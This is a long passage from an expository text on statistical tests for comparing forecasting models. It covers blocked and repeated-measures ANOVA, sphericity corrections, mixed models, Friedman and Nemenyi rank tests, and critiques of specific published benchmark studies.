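$$\text{SST} = \underbrace{b\sum_i(\bar{y}_{i}-\bar{y})^2}_{\text{models}} + \underbrace{k\sum_j(\bar{y}_{\cdot j}-\bar{y})^2}_{\text{blocks}} + \underbrace{\sum_i\sum_j(y_{ij}-\bar{y}_i-\bar{y}_{\cdot j}+\bar{y})^2}_{\text{error}},$$

where $\bar{y}_{\cdot j}$ is the average of all the models on block $j$. The block part has $b-1$ degrees of freedom and the error part has $(k-1)(b-1)$. The test statistic is the mean square for models divided by the mean square for error, with $k-1$ and $(k-1)(b-1)$ degrees of freedom.

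| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between models | 0.0460 | 3 | 0.01533 | 30.7 |
| Between splits | 0.0765 | 9 | 0.00850 | |
| Error | 0.0135 | 27 | 0.00050 | |
| Total | 0.1360 | 39 | | |

The differences between models are exactly as large as before, but F has risen from 6.13 to 30.7 because the error variance has fallen from 0.0025 to 0.0005. Tukey's threshold falls too:

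$$\text{HSD} = q(0.05;\,4,\,27)\sqrt{\frac{0.0005}{10}} = 3.87\times 0.00707 \approx 0.027.$$

Every pair now differs significantly except A and B, whose means are 0.02 apart.

If the correlation were zero, the error variance would stay at about 0.0025 and blocking would only reduce the error degrees of freedom, from 36 to 27. This would raise the critical value of F slightly, from 2.87 to 2.96, and HSD from 0.060 to 0.061. With ten splits, any correlation above about 0.03 more than offsets this loss, but with three splits the correlation has to exceed about 0.14.

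Ignoring real blocks does more harm. An ordinary one-way F test on these scores would compare the small differences between equally good models with the large differences between splits. It would therefore almost never give a false positive, but it would miss many real differences.

### When a shared seed is a block

Researchers often give every model the same list of seeds and then run paired tests. If the models have different architectures, sharing a seed is usually no basis for pairing their runs, because the same seed gives them unrelated starting weights. For example, one network may use the first thousand random numbers for its attention layers and the other for its recurrent gates.

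The available evidence fits this. In Saidd's financial forecasts, the shared seed explained almost none of the variance. *LMEMs for post-hoc analysis of HPO Benchmarking* (Geburek, Mallik and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed a comparison of methods for tuning machine-learning models. The comparison used the same 50 seeds throughout, and no method's results depended significantly on the seed.

A shared data split, by contrast, links the two models' results, because both are trained on the same unusual observations and tested on the same hard cases. A shared seed can therefore link them indirectly if the code also uses it to choose the split. It may also link them when the two models are variants of one network and start from identical weights, although small differences early in training can grow until little of the link remains.

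With few seeds, unnecessary pairing makes a real difference between models harder to detect. For two models with three seeds each, pairing reduces the degrees of freedom from 4 to 2 and raises the critical value of t from 2.78 to 4.30. Researchers should use the experimental design to decide whether the scores are paired, not choose the test that gives the smaller p-value.

### Sphericity

Unlike the one-way test, the blocked F test assumes sphericity. NC3Rs' *Analysis recommendation*, a guide for designers of animal experiments, defines this as the differences between every pair of conditions having the same variance. The assumption matters only for three or more models, because two models form only one pair.

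The assumption that the differences between each pair of models have equal variance fails easily in forecasting, since similar models tend to do badly on the same data. Suppose A, B and C are neural networks whose scores have a pairwise correlation of 0.95, while D is a statistical method whose scores have a correlation of 0.65 with each of theirs. The average correlation is still 0.8, so the error mean square is still 0.0005 and F is still 30.7. But the variance of the difference in scores is 0.00025 between two networks and 0.00175 between a network and D.

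The usual remedy is to shrink both degrees of freedom by a factor $\varepsilon$. Take any $k-1$ independent contrasts between the models, scaled to unit length and at right angles to each other, and let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_{k-1}$ be the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. Then

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\left(\sum_m\lambda_m\right)^2}{(k-1)\sum_m\lambda_m^2}.$$

$\varepsilon$ equals 1 when sphericity holds and can fall as low as $1/(k-1)$. The Greenhouse–Geisser correction estimates it from the sample covariances. In the example with D as the odd one out, $\varepsilon$ is 0.47, so the degrees of freedom fall from 3 and 27 to about 1.4 and 12.7, and the critical value rises from 2.96 to about 4.2. Without the correction, the test would give a false positive about 10 per cent of the time for equally good models with these correlations.

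A second version, the Huynh–Feldt correction, shrinks the degrees of freedom less. According to Lane, Greenhouse–Geisser has lower power, while Huynh–Feldt does not always control false positives. The teaching notes *One-way repeated measures ANOVA* recommend Greenhouse–Geisser when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.75 and Huynh–Feldt above it. Lane also describes a multivariate test that does not assume sphericity. It needs more blocks because it estimates every variance and covariance separately. With four models and ten splits, it has only 7 error degrees of freedom.

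Dwyer (2026), in *A Quantitative Experimental Repeated Measures Study of Training Dynamics*, ran a blocked ANOVA in which the seed is a true block. He trained a small language model with six seeds and measured its validation loss at 21 points during each run. Psychologists call this kind of blocked ANOVA a repeated-measures ANOVA because they use it when they measure the same person several times, but the calculation is the same. The result was $F(20, 100) = 10{,}031$. Average loss fell from 8.36 to 2.80 and then rose to 3.90 as training continued.

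Dwyer reports that a diagnostic found sphericity satisfied. That result is uninformative with six seeds, because Mauchly's test, the standard check, needs at least as many blocks as conditions, which here means 21. Neighbouring points in one training run are also likely to be more alike than distant ones, which violates the assumption. The conclusion is safe anyway, because even with the smallest possible $\varepsilon$, 1/20, the critical value would be 6.61, far below the observed F. However, much of that F reflects the untrained network's poor loss. The later rise of 1.10 is more interesting, since the standard deviation between seeds in the table is at most 0.04.

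### Tukey's test needs the blocked error

Many software functions for Tukey's test take only the scores and the model names, so even after a blocked ANOVA they compute MSW without accounting for the blocks. In the running example, the blocked ANOVA gives F = 30.7, but Tukey's threshold would then be 0.060 instead of 0.027, and three of the five significant pairs would no longer be significant.

*On Improving Graph Neural Networks for QSAR by Pre-training on Extended-Connectivity Fingerprints* (2026), a study of models that predict molecular properties, cites its paired scores as one reason not to use Tukey's test. Pairing is a good reason to avoid the ordinary test, but a version that uses the error mean square and degrees of freedom from the blocked ANOVA accounts for it.

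It still assumes sphericity, and correcting F doesn't fix the pairwise tests. In the example with D as the odd one out, the single threshold of 0.027 is too strict for A against B and too lenient for C against D. Separate paired t tests, with Holm's correction for the six pairs, avoid this because each uses the variance of its own difference. The gap of 0.02 between A and B then has $t = 4.0$ on 9 degrees of freedom, and all six pairs are significant. With only a few blocks, though, each variance estimate is imprecise, and the pooled version is more powerful if sphericity roughly holds.

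### A protocol for repeated cross-validation

*Practically Significant Method Comparison Protocols for Machine Learning* (Ash, Wognum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full procedure of this kind for drug discovery. For datasets of 500 to 100,000 molecules, it recommends five repeats of five-fold cross-validation, with every method trained and tested on the same folds. This gives 25 scores per method. A repeated-measures ANOVA treats the folds as blocks, and Tukey's test then uses the ANOVA's error sum of squares. If the study uses several metrics, the researcher divides the significance level for the ANOVAs by the number of metrics. Forecasters would have to replace the random folds with successive forecast dates.

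One of their examples compares three models that predict the solubility of 2,173 compounds. ChemProp, a neural network, had a mean absolute error 0.07 lower than LightGBM, a method based on decision trees (simultaneous interval 0.06 to 0.08). To show why this difference matters, they used the predictions to filter compounds. ChemProp found 17 percentage points more of the soluble compounds, at about the same precision.

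Ash and colleagues prefer these parametric tests to rank tests such as the Friedman test, which is used for the same design. They argue that rank tests also require independent scores, and that their other assumptions are often harder to check. Rank tests have less power when the errors are close to normal, and ANOVA tolerates moderate departures from normality. Their most persuasive argument is that a difference in means shows the size of the effect, with an interval in the units of the metric that a chemist can compare with the accuracy a project needs. Getting such an interval from a rank test takes extra work. However, rank tests have more power when a few runs fail badly, as sometimes happens with neural forecasters.

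The serious objection is that the 25 scores come from overlapping folds. Ash and colleagues acknowledge the overlap but call the scores "sufficiently independent". Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, measured how often a test that ignores the overlap gives a false positive. They made two copies of a dataset and scrambled the labels of the same fraction of cases in each, choosing the cases separately. The same algorithm trained on either copy has the same expected accuracy, so any significant difference is a false positive. Over 420 combinations of data, sample size, noise and tuning, a paired t test on one ten-fold cross-validation gave a false positive 19 per cent of the time on average. With 30 repeats of the cross-validation, the rate was 77 per cent. It keeps rising towards 100 per cent with more repeats, because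 they add scores but no data.

Zeng and colleagues did not test Ash's exact procedure, but that procedure relies on the same assumption. The correction for overlapping folds from the previous section would divide a t statistic from 25 such scores by about 2.7. If the correlation is as high as that correction assumes, an uncorrected test of two equally good methods gives a false positive about 45 per cent of the time. Widening the intervals in the solubility example by the same factor leaves ChemProp clearly ahead of LightGBM, but the difference of 0.02 in mean absolute error between two versions of ChemProp might no longer be statistically significant.

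In a study of atomic properties, *QT-Net* (2026) averages the folds within each repeat before the ANOVA. This helps only a little, because the five averages still come from the same data. If all 25 scores are equally correlated, the standard error is still too small by the same factor, and the test is stricter only because it has fewer degrees of freedom. The false-positive rate for one pair falls from about 45 to about 36 per cent.

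Zeng and colleagues propose a different design, in which the researcher splits the data into two halves in each repeat and cross-validates separately within each half. The halves share no observations, so comparing their results gives a direct estimate of the variance, and comparing results across repeats gives the correlation. The design controlled false positives in nearly all their simulations. However, each model trains on less than half the data, and this could change which model is better. Also, the two halves of a single time series would not be independent.

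Repeating cross-validation is still useful because it gives a steadier estimate of accuracy. The problem of dependence also affects repeated random splits. Ash and colleagues advise against them for this reason, but a reader, Jackson Burns, questioned the advice in a comment on their preprint, *Practically significant method comparison protocols for machine learning* (2024), pointing out that repeated cross-validation is very similar. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) gives him some support. On sets of 300 medical images, it found no clear difference after 20 splits between how much the two methods reduced the variance of benchmark results.

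### Several runs on several series

A forecasting study often has two layers, with several series and several runs of each model on every series. A mixed-effects model handles both. It treats the models as fixed effects, because the researcher wants to compare these particular ones, and the series as random effects, a sample from a larger population. For run $r$ of model $i$ on series $j$,

$$y_{ijr} = \mu+\tau_i+u_j+v_{ij}+e_{ijr}.$$

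The random intercept $u_j$ makes a series harder or easier for every model. The interaction $v_{ij}$ makes it harder or easier for one model in particular, and $e_{ijr}$ is the variation between runs. With $s$ series and $n$ runs of each model on each, the difference between two models' means has variance

$$2\left(\frac{\sigma_v^2}{s}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{sn}\right).$$

The intercept cancels, as it does in a blocked ANOVA, but the interaction does not, and only more series reduce it.

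A statistical model without the interaction $v_{ij}$ finds differences too often because it treats all the runs on a series as separate evidence about which forecasting model is better. Suppose four forecasting models each have ten runs on each of ten series, and $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_e$ are both 0.05. The true standard error of a difference between two models is 0.023. Leaving out the interaction moves some of its variance into the residual variance, which is then divided by the 100 runs per model, so the estimated standard error is only 0.009. A test of two models that are equally good on average would then find a difference about 44 per cent of the time.

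When no scores are missing, a simple way to avoid this mistake is to average each model's runs within each series and apply the blocked ANOVA to the averages. Its error term then includes the interaction between model and series. UCSD Psychology's *Within-Subject Designs* lists repeated-measures ANOVA as a mixed model with one random intercept, which is enough when there is one score per model and block. The full mixed model is more useful when scores are missing or run counts differ. Tukey's test can then compare the forecasting models' estimated means, provided that their standard errors come from a mixed model with the right random effects.

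Geburek and colleagues do this for their tuning methods, with more than 30 benchmark settings and 50 seeds on each. Their basic formula has a random intercept for the benchmark but no interaction. Yet they find that the gap between two of the methods depends on whether the user's initial guess about good settings was helpful, which is an interaction. Leaving interactions out is a serious problem with 50 seeds per setting. They warn that complex models can produce false differences and suggest a simple ANOVA when in doubt, but that is safer only if the researcher averages over the seeds first.

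*Time Series Forecasting based on Solana Digital Asset Dataset* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares eight models on 1,584 cryptocurrency tokens, using a random intercept for each token and one error score per model and token. It also omits the interaction between model and token, but this does no harm because, with only one score per pair, the residual already contains the interaction. The statistic for testing whether the models differ is twice the gain in log-likelihood from adding the model effects. If the models are equally good, it approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 7 degrees of freedom.

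The errors are in dollars of market value, and for PatchTST the median error was about 6,100 while the variance was about $8\times10^{20}$, so a few tokens would dominate any comparison of raw means. Xiao and colleagues rightly suggest taking logarithms of skewed errors. All the test forecasts also cover the same three days in March 2025. If those days happened to suit one model, it could have had an advantage on hundreds of tokens at once, which a random intercept for each token cannot remove.

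### Prompts for language-model forecasters

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, applied a mixed model to questions instead of series. They gave four language models 100 yes/no questions that resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. They asked each model every question with a plain control prompt and with 37 variations, such as an instruction to start from the historical frequency of similar events. This produced 14,781 forecasts, with 419 answers missing.

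The researchers paired the scores by subtracting the control prompt's Brier score from each forecast's Brier score, using the same question and model. For the prompt "Frequency-Based Reasoning", the differences had a standard deviation of 0.114. Individual Brier scores had standard deviations of 0.13 to 0.17, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.7 between the two prompts' scores. Without pairing, the study would have needed nearly four times as many questions for the same precision.

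Two analyses planned in advance gave different results. The main one was a mixed model with the prompt as a fixed effect and random intercepts for questions and language models. It detected effects for only two prompts, "Bayesian Reasoning" and "Propose-Evaluate-Select", which made forecasts worse by 0.030 and 0.033. The simpler analysis, a t test on each prompt's differences, also detected harm from those two, but it found three prompts that helped. The most helpful, "Frequency-Based Reasoning", improved forecasts by 0.019 on average. Both analyses controlled the false discovery rate.

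The mixed-model estimates appear to measure each prompt's difference from the average prompt, not from the control. They add up to almost exactly zero, and each is lower than its t-test counterpart by about 0.005, the average improvement of all 37 prompts over the control. For Frequency-Based Reasoning, the estimate fell from 0.019 to 0.014, and its standard error also fell slightly. The change of baseline, rather than the random intercepts, therefore seems to explain why three apparent false positives disappeared in the mixed model.

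The table also seems to correct its p-values twice for the 37 prompts. The z statistic of −2.56 for Frequency-Based Reasoning corresponds to an uncorrected p-value of 0.01, which a single correction should raise to 0.128. The table instead lists 0.128 as the value before correction and 0.774 as the value after it. The same two prompts remain significant if the correction is applied only once.

The t tests compare each prompt with the control, but they treat four models' answers to the same question as independent. If the differences on a question had a correlation of 0.3 across models, the t statistic for Frequency-Based Reasoning would fall from 3.3 to about 2.4. If every prompt's t statistic were adjusted in the same way, none of the 37 prompts, including the two harmful ones, would remain significant after correction. A better analysis would enter the control as a 38th prompt, add a random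 interaction between prompt and question, and compare each prompt with the control. The interaction is necessary because the four language models serve as repeated runs on each question.

A mixed model can use the remaining scores when an answer is missing, as NC3Rs notes. But 38 per cent of all refusals came from one prompt, which told the models to abstain if they could not forecast the question. If they abstained on the harder questions, the remaining scores come from an easier set, and the random intercepts only partly correct for this.

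In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 prompts, made up of combinations of the most promising earlier ones and others from developers' tools and published papers. They also added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, to the original four. In the t tests, six prompts beat the control before correction and none did afterwards. The study reused the same 100 questions, which favoured any prompt that had done well on them by luck the first time. The combinations still showed no reliable gain, which supports the researchers' view that small changes of wording do little to improve forecasting accuracy, at least for these models.

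## Rank tests over many time series

The blocked ANOVA averages losses over series, which is useful only if the losses have similar scales. Forecasting studies often mix series whose errors differ by factors of hundreds, so the average depends mostly on the few series with the largest errors. In the comparison of five long-horizon models by Brigato and colleagues, TimeMixer's MSE averaged 2,408 over 14 datasets, while the other four models averaged between 0.57 and 0.80. Nearly all of TimeMixer's average came from its failure on the Exchange data. When the five models are ranked on each dataset, TimeMixer's average rank is 3.00, the middle of the five ranks.

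One dataset can also dominate an average when no run fails. iTransformer had the lowest average MSE, 0.570, compared with 0.712 for TimeXer. Almost all of that lead came from MotorImagery, a set of brain recordings on which forecast errors were unusually large. Without it, the averages are 0.483 and 0.486.

Ranking the models on each series removes the scale of their errors. In 2006 Janez Demšar recommended rank tests for comparing classifiers over many datasets, and forecasters have since adopted his procedure. A Friedman test first compares all the models, and pairwise tests follow if it rejects the hypothesis that the models perform equally.

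### The Friedman test

The researcher ranks the models within each series, giving 1 to the lowest loss, and then averages each model's ranks. Tied models share the average of their places. Suppose A, B, C and D each forecast six series, with these invented losses and their ranks in brackets:

| Series | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 (1) | 0.84 (2) | 0.90 (3) | 0.95 (4) |
| 2 | 12.1 (2) | 11.8 (1) | 12.9 (3) | 13.4 (4) |
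| 3 | 310 (1) | 325 (3) | 322 (2) | 340 (4) |
| 4 | 5.0 (1) | 5.2 (2) | 5.6 (4) | 5.5 (3) |
| 5 | 0.031 (2) | 0.030 (1) | 0.035 (3) | 0.036 (4) |
| 6 | 1,900 (2) | 2,000 (3) | 2,100 (4) | 1,500 (1) |
| Mean loss | 371 | 390 | 407 | 310 |
| Mean rank | 1.50 | 2.00 | 3.17 | 3.33 |

D has the lowest mean loss because it did well on series 6, but it came last on four of the other five series and has the worst mean rank.

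With $b$ series, $k$ models and mean ranks $\bar{R}_i$, the Friedman statistic is

$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12b}{k(k+1)}\sum_i\left(\bar{R}_i-\frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2.$$

If the models are equally good, every ordering within a series is equally likely and each mean rank should be near $(k+1)/2$, here 2.5. The squared deviations from this value sum to 2.39, so $\chi^2_F = 3.6 \times 2.39 = 8.6$. With many series, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom under the null hypothesis. The critical value is 7.81, and the p-value is about 0.035.

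Ronald Iman and James Davenport found in 1980 that this approximation rejects too rarely, and proposed converting the statistic to

$$F_F = \frac{(b-1)\chi^2_F}{b(k-1)-\chi^2_F},$$

with $k-1$ and $(k-1)(b-1)$ degrees of freedom. In the example, $F_F = 5 \times 8.6/(18-8.6) = 4.57$, against a critical value of 3.29, and the p-value falls to about 0.018. When there are no ties, $F_F$ is exactly the F statistic from a blocked ANOVA on the ranks. The sum of squares for blocks is zero, because every series has the same average rank.

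The term $b(k-1)$, here 18, is the maximum value of $\chi^2_F$, reached when the models rank in the same order on every series. Dividing $\chi^2_F$ by this maximum gives Kendall's $W$, an effect size between 0 and 1. In the example, $W$ is 0.48.

If the errors are normal with equal variances, a Friedman test of four models needs about 131 series to match the power of a blocked ANOVA on 100.

### Nemenyi's critical difference

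Peter Nemenyi's test of 1963 does for mean ranks what Tukey's HSD does for mean losses. If the models are equally good, the difference between two models' ranks on one series has variance $k(k+1)/6$. The researcher therefore has no variance to estimate, and the critical value comes from the studentized range with infinite degrees of freedom, 3.63 for four models. Two models differ significantly if their mean ranks are at least this far apart:

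$$\text{CD} = \frac{q(\alpha;\,k,\,\infty)}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6b}}.$$

For the six series, the critical difference is $2.57 \times 0.745$, or about 1.91. The largest gap, between A and D, is 1.83, so no pair differs significantly even though the Friedman test rejects. A seventh series would lower the critical difference to 1.77, and A and D would then differ significantly if their mean ranks stayed the same. The ANOVA F-test can also reject when Tukey's HSD finds no significant pair.

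As with Tukey's test, the $\sqrt{2}$ needs care, because papers often leave it out of the formula and use a $q$ already divided by $\sqrt{2}$.

### Twenty-four models on 38 houses

*Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (Neupane, 2026) followed Demšar's procedure to compare 24 forecasting configurations on the daily electricity use of 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq. The homes' typical consumption differed by a factor of five. The loss was a scaled score for the whole predicted distribution, not only its centre. For forecasts up to a week ahead, the Friedman statistic was 655.5 out of a possible 874, so the rankings were largely similar across homes.

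The critical difference was 5.90 ranks. An average of seven models had the best mean rank, 3.55, and AutoARIMA, a classical statistical method, came ninth with 9.42. The gap of 5.87 between them is slightly too small to be significant.

Nemenyi's test is so strict here because it assumes the variance that random rankings would produce. If all 24 configurations were ranked at random, the difference between two configurations' ranks in a single house would have a standard deviation of 10. The ranks of two good models that are both near the top in almost every house differ by much less, but the test uses the same threshold for them.

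Neupane therefore also compared the best-ranked configuration with each of the others using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test takes the difference in loss between two models in each house, ranks the differences by absolute size, and compares the rank total of the positive differences with that of the negative ones. After Holm's correction, the seven-model average was significantly better than every other configuration except Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-Bolt, three networks pretrained on large collections of other time series. For forecasts one day ahead, Chronos-2 beat all 23 alternatives, including the seven-model average, whose mean rank was only 0.73 places worse.

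These results are somewhat less secure than the corrected p-values suggest. Holm's correction covered 23 comparisons, but Neupane picked the configuration to compare with the others after seeing which one ranked best. The 38 houses are also not independent blocks, because they are in one city and went through the same winter. They shared shocks such as the abrupt start of the heating season in December 2024, which every model missed.

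A similar problem affects Saidd's financial comparison, where the 24 combinations of asset and horizon come from only 12 assets. Counting each asset once raises the critical difference for his nine models from about 2.5 to 3.5 ranks.

### What ranks discard

Within a series, rank tests count a win by 0.1 per cent as much as a win by 50 per cent. This keeps a diverging run from dominating the comparison, but it hides large differences that matter to a user.

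The two kinds of average can disagree, as a study of stock prices shows. *The Statistical Significance of the Inclusion of Graph Neural Networks* (Gregnanin, De Smedt and colleagues, 2026) tests eight neural networks on 90 large American stocks, running each network with and without an added component that represents recent prices as a graph. For a recurrent network called BiGRU, the version with the graph had the lower one-day RMSE on 60 of the 90 stocks, which is significant under a sign test. But its average RMSE was higher, 2.17 against 2.04, and a paired t test on the same scores was also significant, so the two tests, taken at face value, favour opposite models.

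Both can be right if the graph version's error is usually slightly lower but sometimes much higher. The errors appear to be in dollars, so expensive shares also have more weight in the average. An investor with equal amounts of money in every stock would need percentage errors to choose between the versions.

The Wilcoxon test is a compromise because it ranks the differences by size but does not use the sizes themselves. The differences must be comparable across series, so the researcher should first scale the losses or take their logarithms. In the six-series example, A beats D on five series, and a sign test gives a p-value of 0.22. The Wilcoxon test on log losses gives 0.44 because D's one win is the largest of the six differences.

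### Magnitude-aware ranks

Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek (2026), in *MARS*, propose putting the magnitudes back by weighting each rank. For an accuracy score $y$, where higher is better, a model's weight on one dataset is

$$w = \frac{y_{\max}-y_{\min}}{y-y_{\min}}.$$

The best model has a weight of 1, and the weight grows as a model's score approaches the worst score. The formula would divide by zero for the worst model, so that model gets the largest of the other weights plus the largest jump between neighbouring weights. A model's final score is the average of its rank times its weight, and lower is better. The method also rescales Nemenyi's critical difference by the spread of the weighted ranks.

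The evidence comes from six invented scenarios. In one, method A scores 0.95 and method B scores 0.50 on 20 datasets; on another 20, A scores 0.94 and B scores 0.95. Method C always scores 0.30. A and B have the same ordinary mean rank, 1.5. Their weighted scores are 1.52 for A and 3.75 for B, which better reflects A's large lead on the first 20 datasets.

That result depends on C, however. With only two models, the worse one always gets a weight of 2, however large or small the gap between them. Without C, A and B tie again at 2.5.

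The weights can also improve a model's score when its accuracy falls. Suppose three models score 0.900, 0.801 and 0.800 on a dataset. The second model has a weight of 100 and a weighted rank of 200. If its accuracy fell to 0.800, it would tie for last place, but its weighted rank would drop to about 5, which is a better score. A single dataset like this could also dominate the average across all datasets, which ranks are supposed to prevent.

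In the most realistic scenario, eight methods compete on 40 datasets. One has a true accuracy of 0.92 and another 0.85, and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The average gap between these two methods would be nearly 16 standard errors. The ordinary tests separate them, but the new test does not. Rajabinasab and colleagues defend this result by arguing that noise could occasionally reverse the order of the two methods. That would happen on fewer than 1 per cent of datasets, which is no reason to doubt which method is better on average. None of the scenarios measures how often the new test finds a difference between equally good models.

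A simpler way to keep the magnitudes is to take the geometric mean of the ratios of each model's error to a simple baseline's, which Neupane also reports. This gives every house equal weight and still distinguishes a 1 per cent improvement from a 20 per cent one. A paired test on the logs of those ratios would add a measure of uncertainty.

### How the other models affect a comparison

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2016), in *Should We Really Use Post-Hoc Tests Based on Mean-Ranks?*, raise a more fundamental objection to Nemenyi's test. Adding or removing other models can change whether the difference between A and B is significant, even though their losses stay the same.

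Suppose A and B forecast 20 series and each beats the other on ten. Three more models join the comparison, making five, so the critical difference is 1.36. The result for A and B then depends on where the newcomers finish:

| Where the three other models finish | Mean rank of A | Mean rank of B | Nemenyi's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between A and B when A wins, behind both when B wins | 1.5 | 3.0 | A is better |
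| Behind both on every series | 1.5 | 1.5 | no difference |
| Between A and B when B wins, behind both when A wins | 3.0 | 1.5 | B is better |

Adding a model to the comparison raises each existing model's mean rank by the share of series on which the new model beats it. In a mild example from Brigato and colleagues' results, PatchTST and iTransformer had the same mean rank, 2.93, among the original five models. The researchers then added a sixth, iPatch, which beat PatchTST on 8 of the 14 datasets and iTransformer on 11. The mean ranks of PatchTST and iTransformer rose to 3.50 and 3.71, respectively, although neither model had changed.

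The dependence on other models is partly useful. If three competitors finish between A and B, the difference in performance between A and B is probably larger than if none do, so the rank gap is a rough measure of that difference. But the researcher chooses which models to include, and adding several variants of one architecture can unintentionally widen the rank gap between two unrelated models.

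Tukey's HSD also depends on the other models, but less severely. The gap between the mean losses of A and D is 0.09 in the running example regardless of the other models, so they can't reverse the order of A and D. They do affect the threshold for significance. Going from four models to twelve raised it from 0.060 to 0.075. Adding just one model with a standard deviation of 0.20 would increase the pooled variance and raise the threshold to about 0.127, so the difference between A and D would no longer be significant. With the Games–Howell test, the other models affect the comparison only through their number.

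Benavoli and colleagues recommend sign tests or Wilcoxon tests, which use only the results of the two models being compared. If the researcher corrects for multiple comparisons, the significance threshold still depends on how many pairs are tested. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) describes corrections for comparing all pairs of models, which have more power than Nemenyi's test.

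### No champion in long-term forecasting

Brigato and colleagues built iPatch, a hybrid of iTransformer and PatchTST, partly to show how easily a new model can appear to be the best. In their 2025 preprint, iPatch had the best mean rank of the six models (3.07) and the second-best average MSE, results that many researchers would have presented as a new state of the art.

The Friedman statistic was 1.14, with a p-value of 0.95. That is under 2 per cent of its maximum, so the models' rankings were barely consistent across datasets. Nemenyi's critical difference for six models and 14 datasets is 2.02, while the largest gap in mean rank was 0.64. If the mean ranks stayed the same, that gap would become significant with about 138 datasets.

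They conclude that there is no real champion. The data are evidence against any model winning on almost every dataset, but they can't rule out a moderate advantage. With 14 datasets, a sign test on one pair of models needs at least 12 wins to reach the 0.05 level. A model that truly beats its rival on 90 per cent of datasets would reach 12 wins about 84 per cent of the time, but one that wins on 75 per cent would do so only 28 per cent of the time.

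The preprint then compares all 15 pairs with sign tests and reports one significant result, iPatch's 11 wins out of 14 against iTransformer, with a p-value of 0.05. The exact two-sided value is

$$p = \frac{2(1+14+91+364)}{2^{14}} = \frac{940}{16{,}384} \approx 0.057,$$

which is above the threshold. The preprint also mentions no correction for the 15 tests. Holm's method would raise the p-value to 0.86, and at least 13 wins would be necessary for significance. One could argue that iPatch against iTransformer was the natural comparison to plan, since iPatch is an upgrade of that model, and that it needs no correction. Even then the result narrowly misses.

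The 14 datasets are not fully independent either, because four of them come from two electrical transformers, each recorded both hourly and every 15 minutes. The claim that iPatch "statistically outperforms" its predecessor is therefore not well supported, although the paper presents it as an example of a substantiated claim.

The broader argument does not depend on that test. The journal version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2026), extends the comparison to eight models and about 5,000 trained networks. It again finds that slight changes to the experimental set-up or the metric can overturn the belief that new models are advancing the field. It still uses 14 datasets, and the additional models raise the critical difference to 2.8 ranks. Adding datasets would help separate the models more than adding architectures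 would.

### The dispute over the M3 competition

Forecasters argued about such tests well before neural networks dominated the field. Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon published the results of the M3 competition in 2000, comparing forecasting methods on 3,003 series without significance tests. Koning, Franses, Hibon and a fourth researcher added these tests in *The M3 Competition* (2005), comparing each method with the best one and with the average of all the methods.

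The rank-based comparison with the best gives each method's mean rank an interval that extends half of Nemenyi's critical difference on either side. A method is significantly worse than the best if their intervals do not overlap, which happens exactly when their mean ranks differ by more than the critical difference. Open Forecasting's tutorial *Accuracy of forecasting methods* therefore calls this test equivalent to Nemenyi's. Hsu's original procedure has a lower threshold, suited to the narrower question of whether each method is worse than the best.

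The tutorial also describes the test as a comparison of medians, which is not generally correct. Suppose A's losses on three series are 1, 5 and 6, and B's are 2, 4 and 7. A has the lower loss on two of the three series, and so the better mean rank, but its median loss is higher (5, compared with 4 for B).

Koning and colleagues confirmed that some methods were significantly better than others, and that complex methods were not more accurate than simple ones. Another M3 conclusion was that a combination of three methods was better than the methods it combined, but they found this "not proven".

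Armstrong (2007), in *Significance Tests Harm Progress in Forecasting*, replied that Koning and colleagues had tested the wrong null hypothesis. The original study had compared the combined forecast with the typical component, and the combined forecast's error was 4.7 per cent lower. Koning and colleagues had tested whether it beat all the components, including the best. Armstrong argued that a comparison with the best component matters only to forecasters who know in advance which one it will be, and few do. He also listed 30 earlier studies in which combining forecasts gave an error 12.5 per cent lower, on average, than the typical component's.

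Armstrong is right that the two comparisons answer different questions, and that a reader could easily mistake "not proven" for evidence against combining. But the direction of his result was never in doubt. For a simple average of three forecasts $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ of a value $x$,

$$\left|\frac{f_1+f_2+f_3}{3}-x\right| \le \frac{|f_1-x|+|f_2-x|+|f_3-x|}{3}.$$

The MAE of the average therefore cannot exceed the average MAE of the components, and the same holds for RMSE and the Brier score. Thirty studies that agree on the direction add little to this, though they show that the gain is often large enough to be worth having. Armstrong is right that a significance test of whether combining beats the typical component would be pointless, but this mathematical guarantee is a stronger reason than the one he gives.

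The answer to Koning and colleagues' question was not obvious in advance, and it matters to anyone with enough past data to identify a good component, but their result leaves the question open. A confidence interval for the difference between the combination and its best component would have been more informative than "not proven". Armstrong recommends confidence intervals but gives none for his 4.7 per cent.

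They also disagreed about accuracy measures. Koning and colleagues found significant agreement between the rankings from different measures, and Armstrong worried that readers would conclude that the choice of measure hardly matters. Rankings can be far more similar than chance would produce and still put different models first. In the stock study by Gregnanin and colleagues, adding the graph component to an LSTM lowered the MAE on 64 of 90 stocks, which is significant, but lowered the RMSE on only 50, which is not.

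Koning and colleagues argued that forecast comparisons need rigorous testing because descriptive statistics alone can mislead. Armstrong argued that researchers should never use significance tests to report findings and should rely instead on effect sizes, intervals, replications and meta-analyses. His position was far from normal practice, since by his own count 11 of the 12 papers in one 2005 issue of the *International Journal of Forecasting* used significance tests. The iPatch case supports Koning and colleagues on the need for some measure of uncertainty, because the best mean rank of six looked impressive until the Friedman test gave reason for caution. An interval for the gap in mean rank would have done the same.

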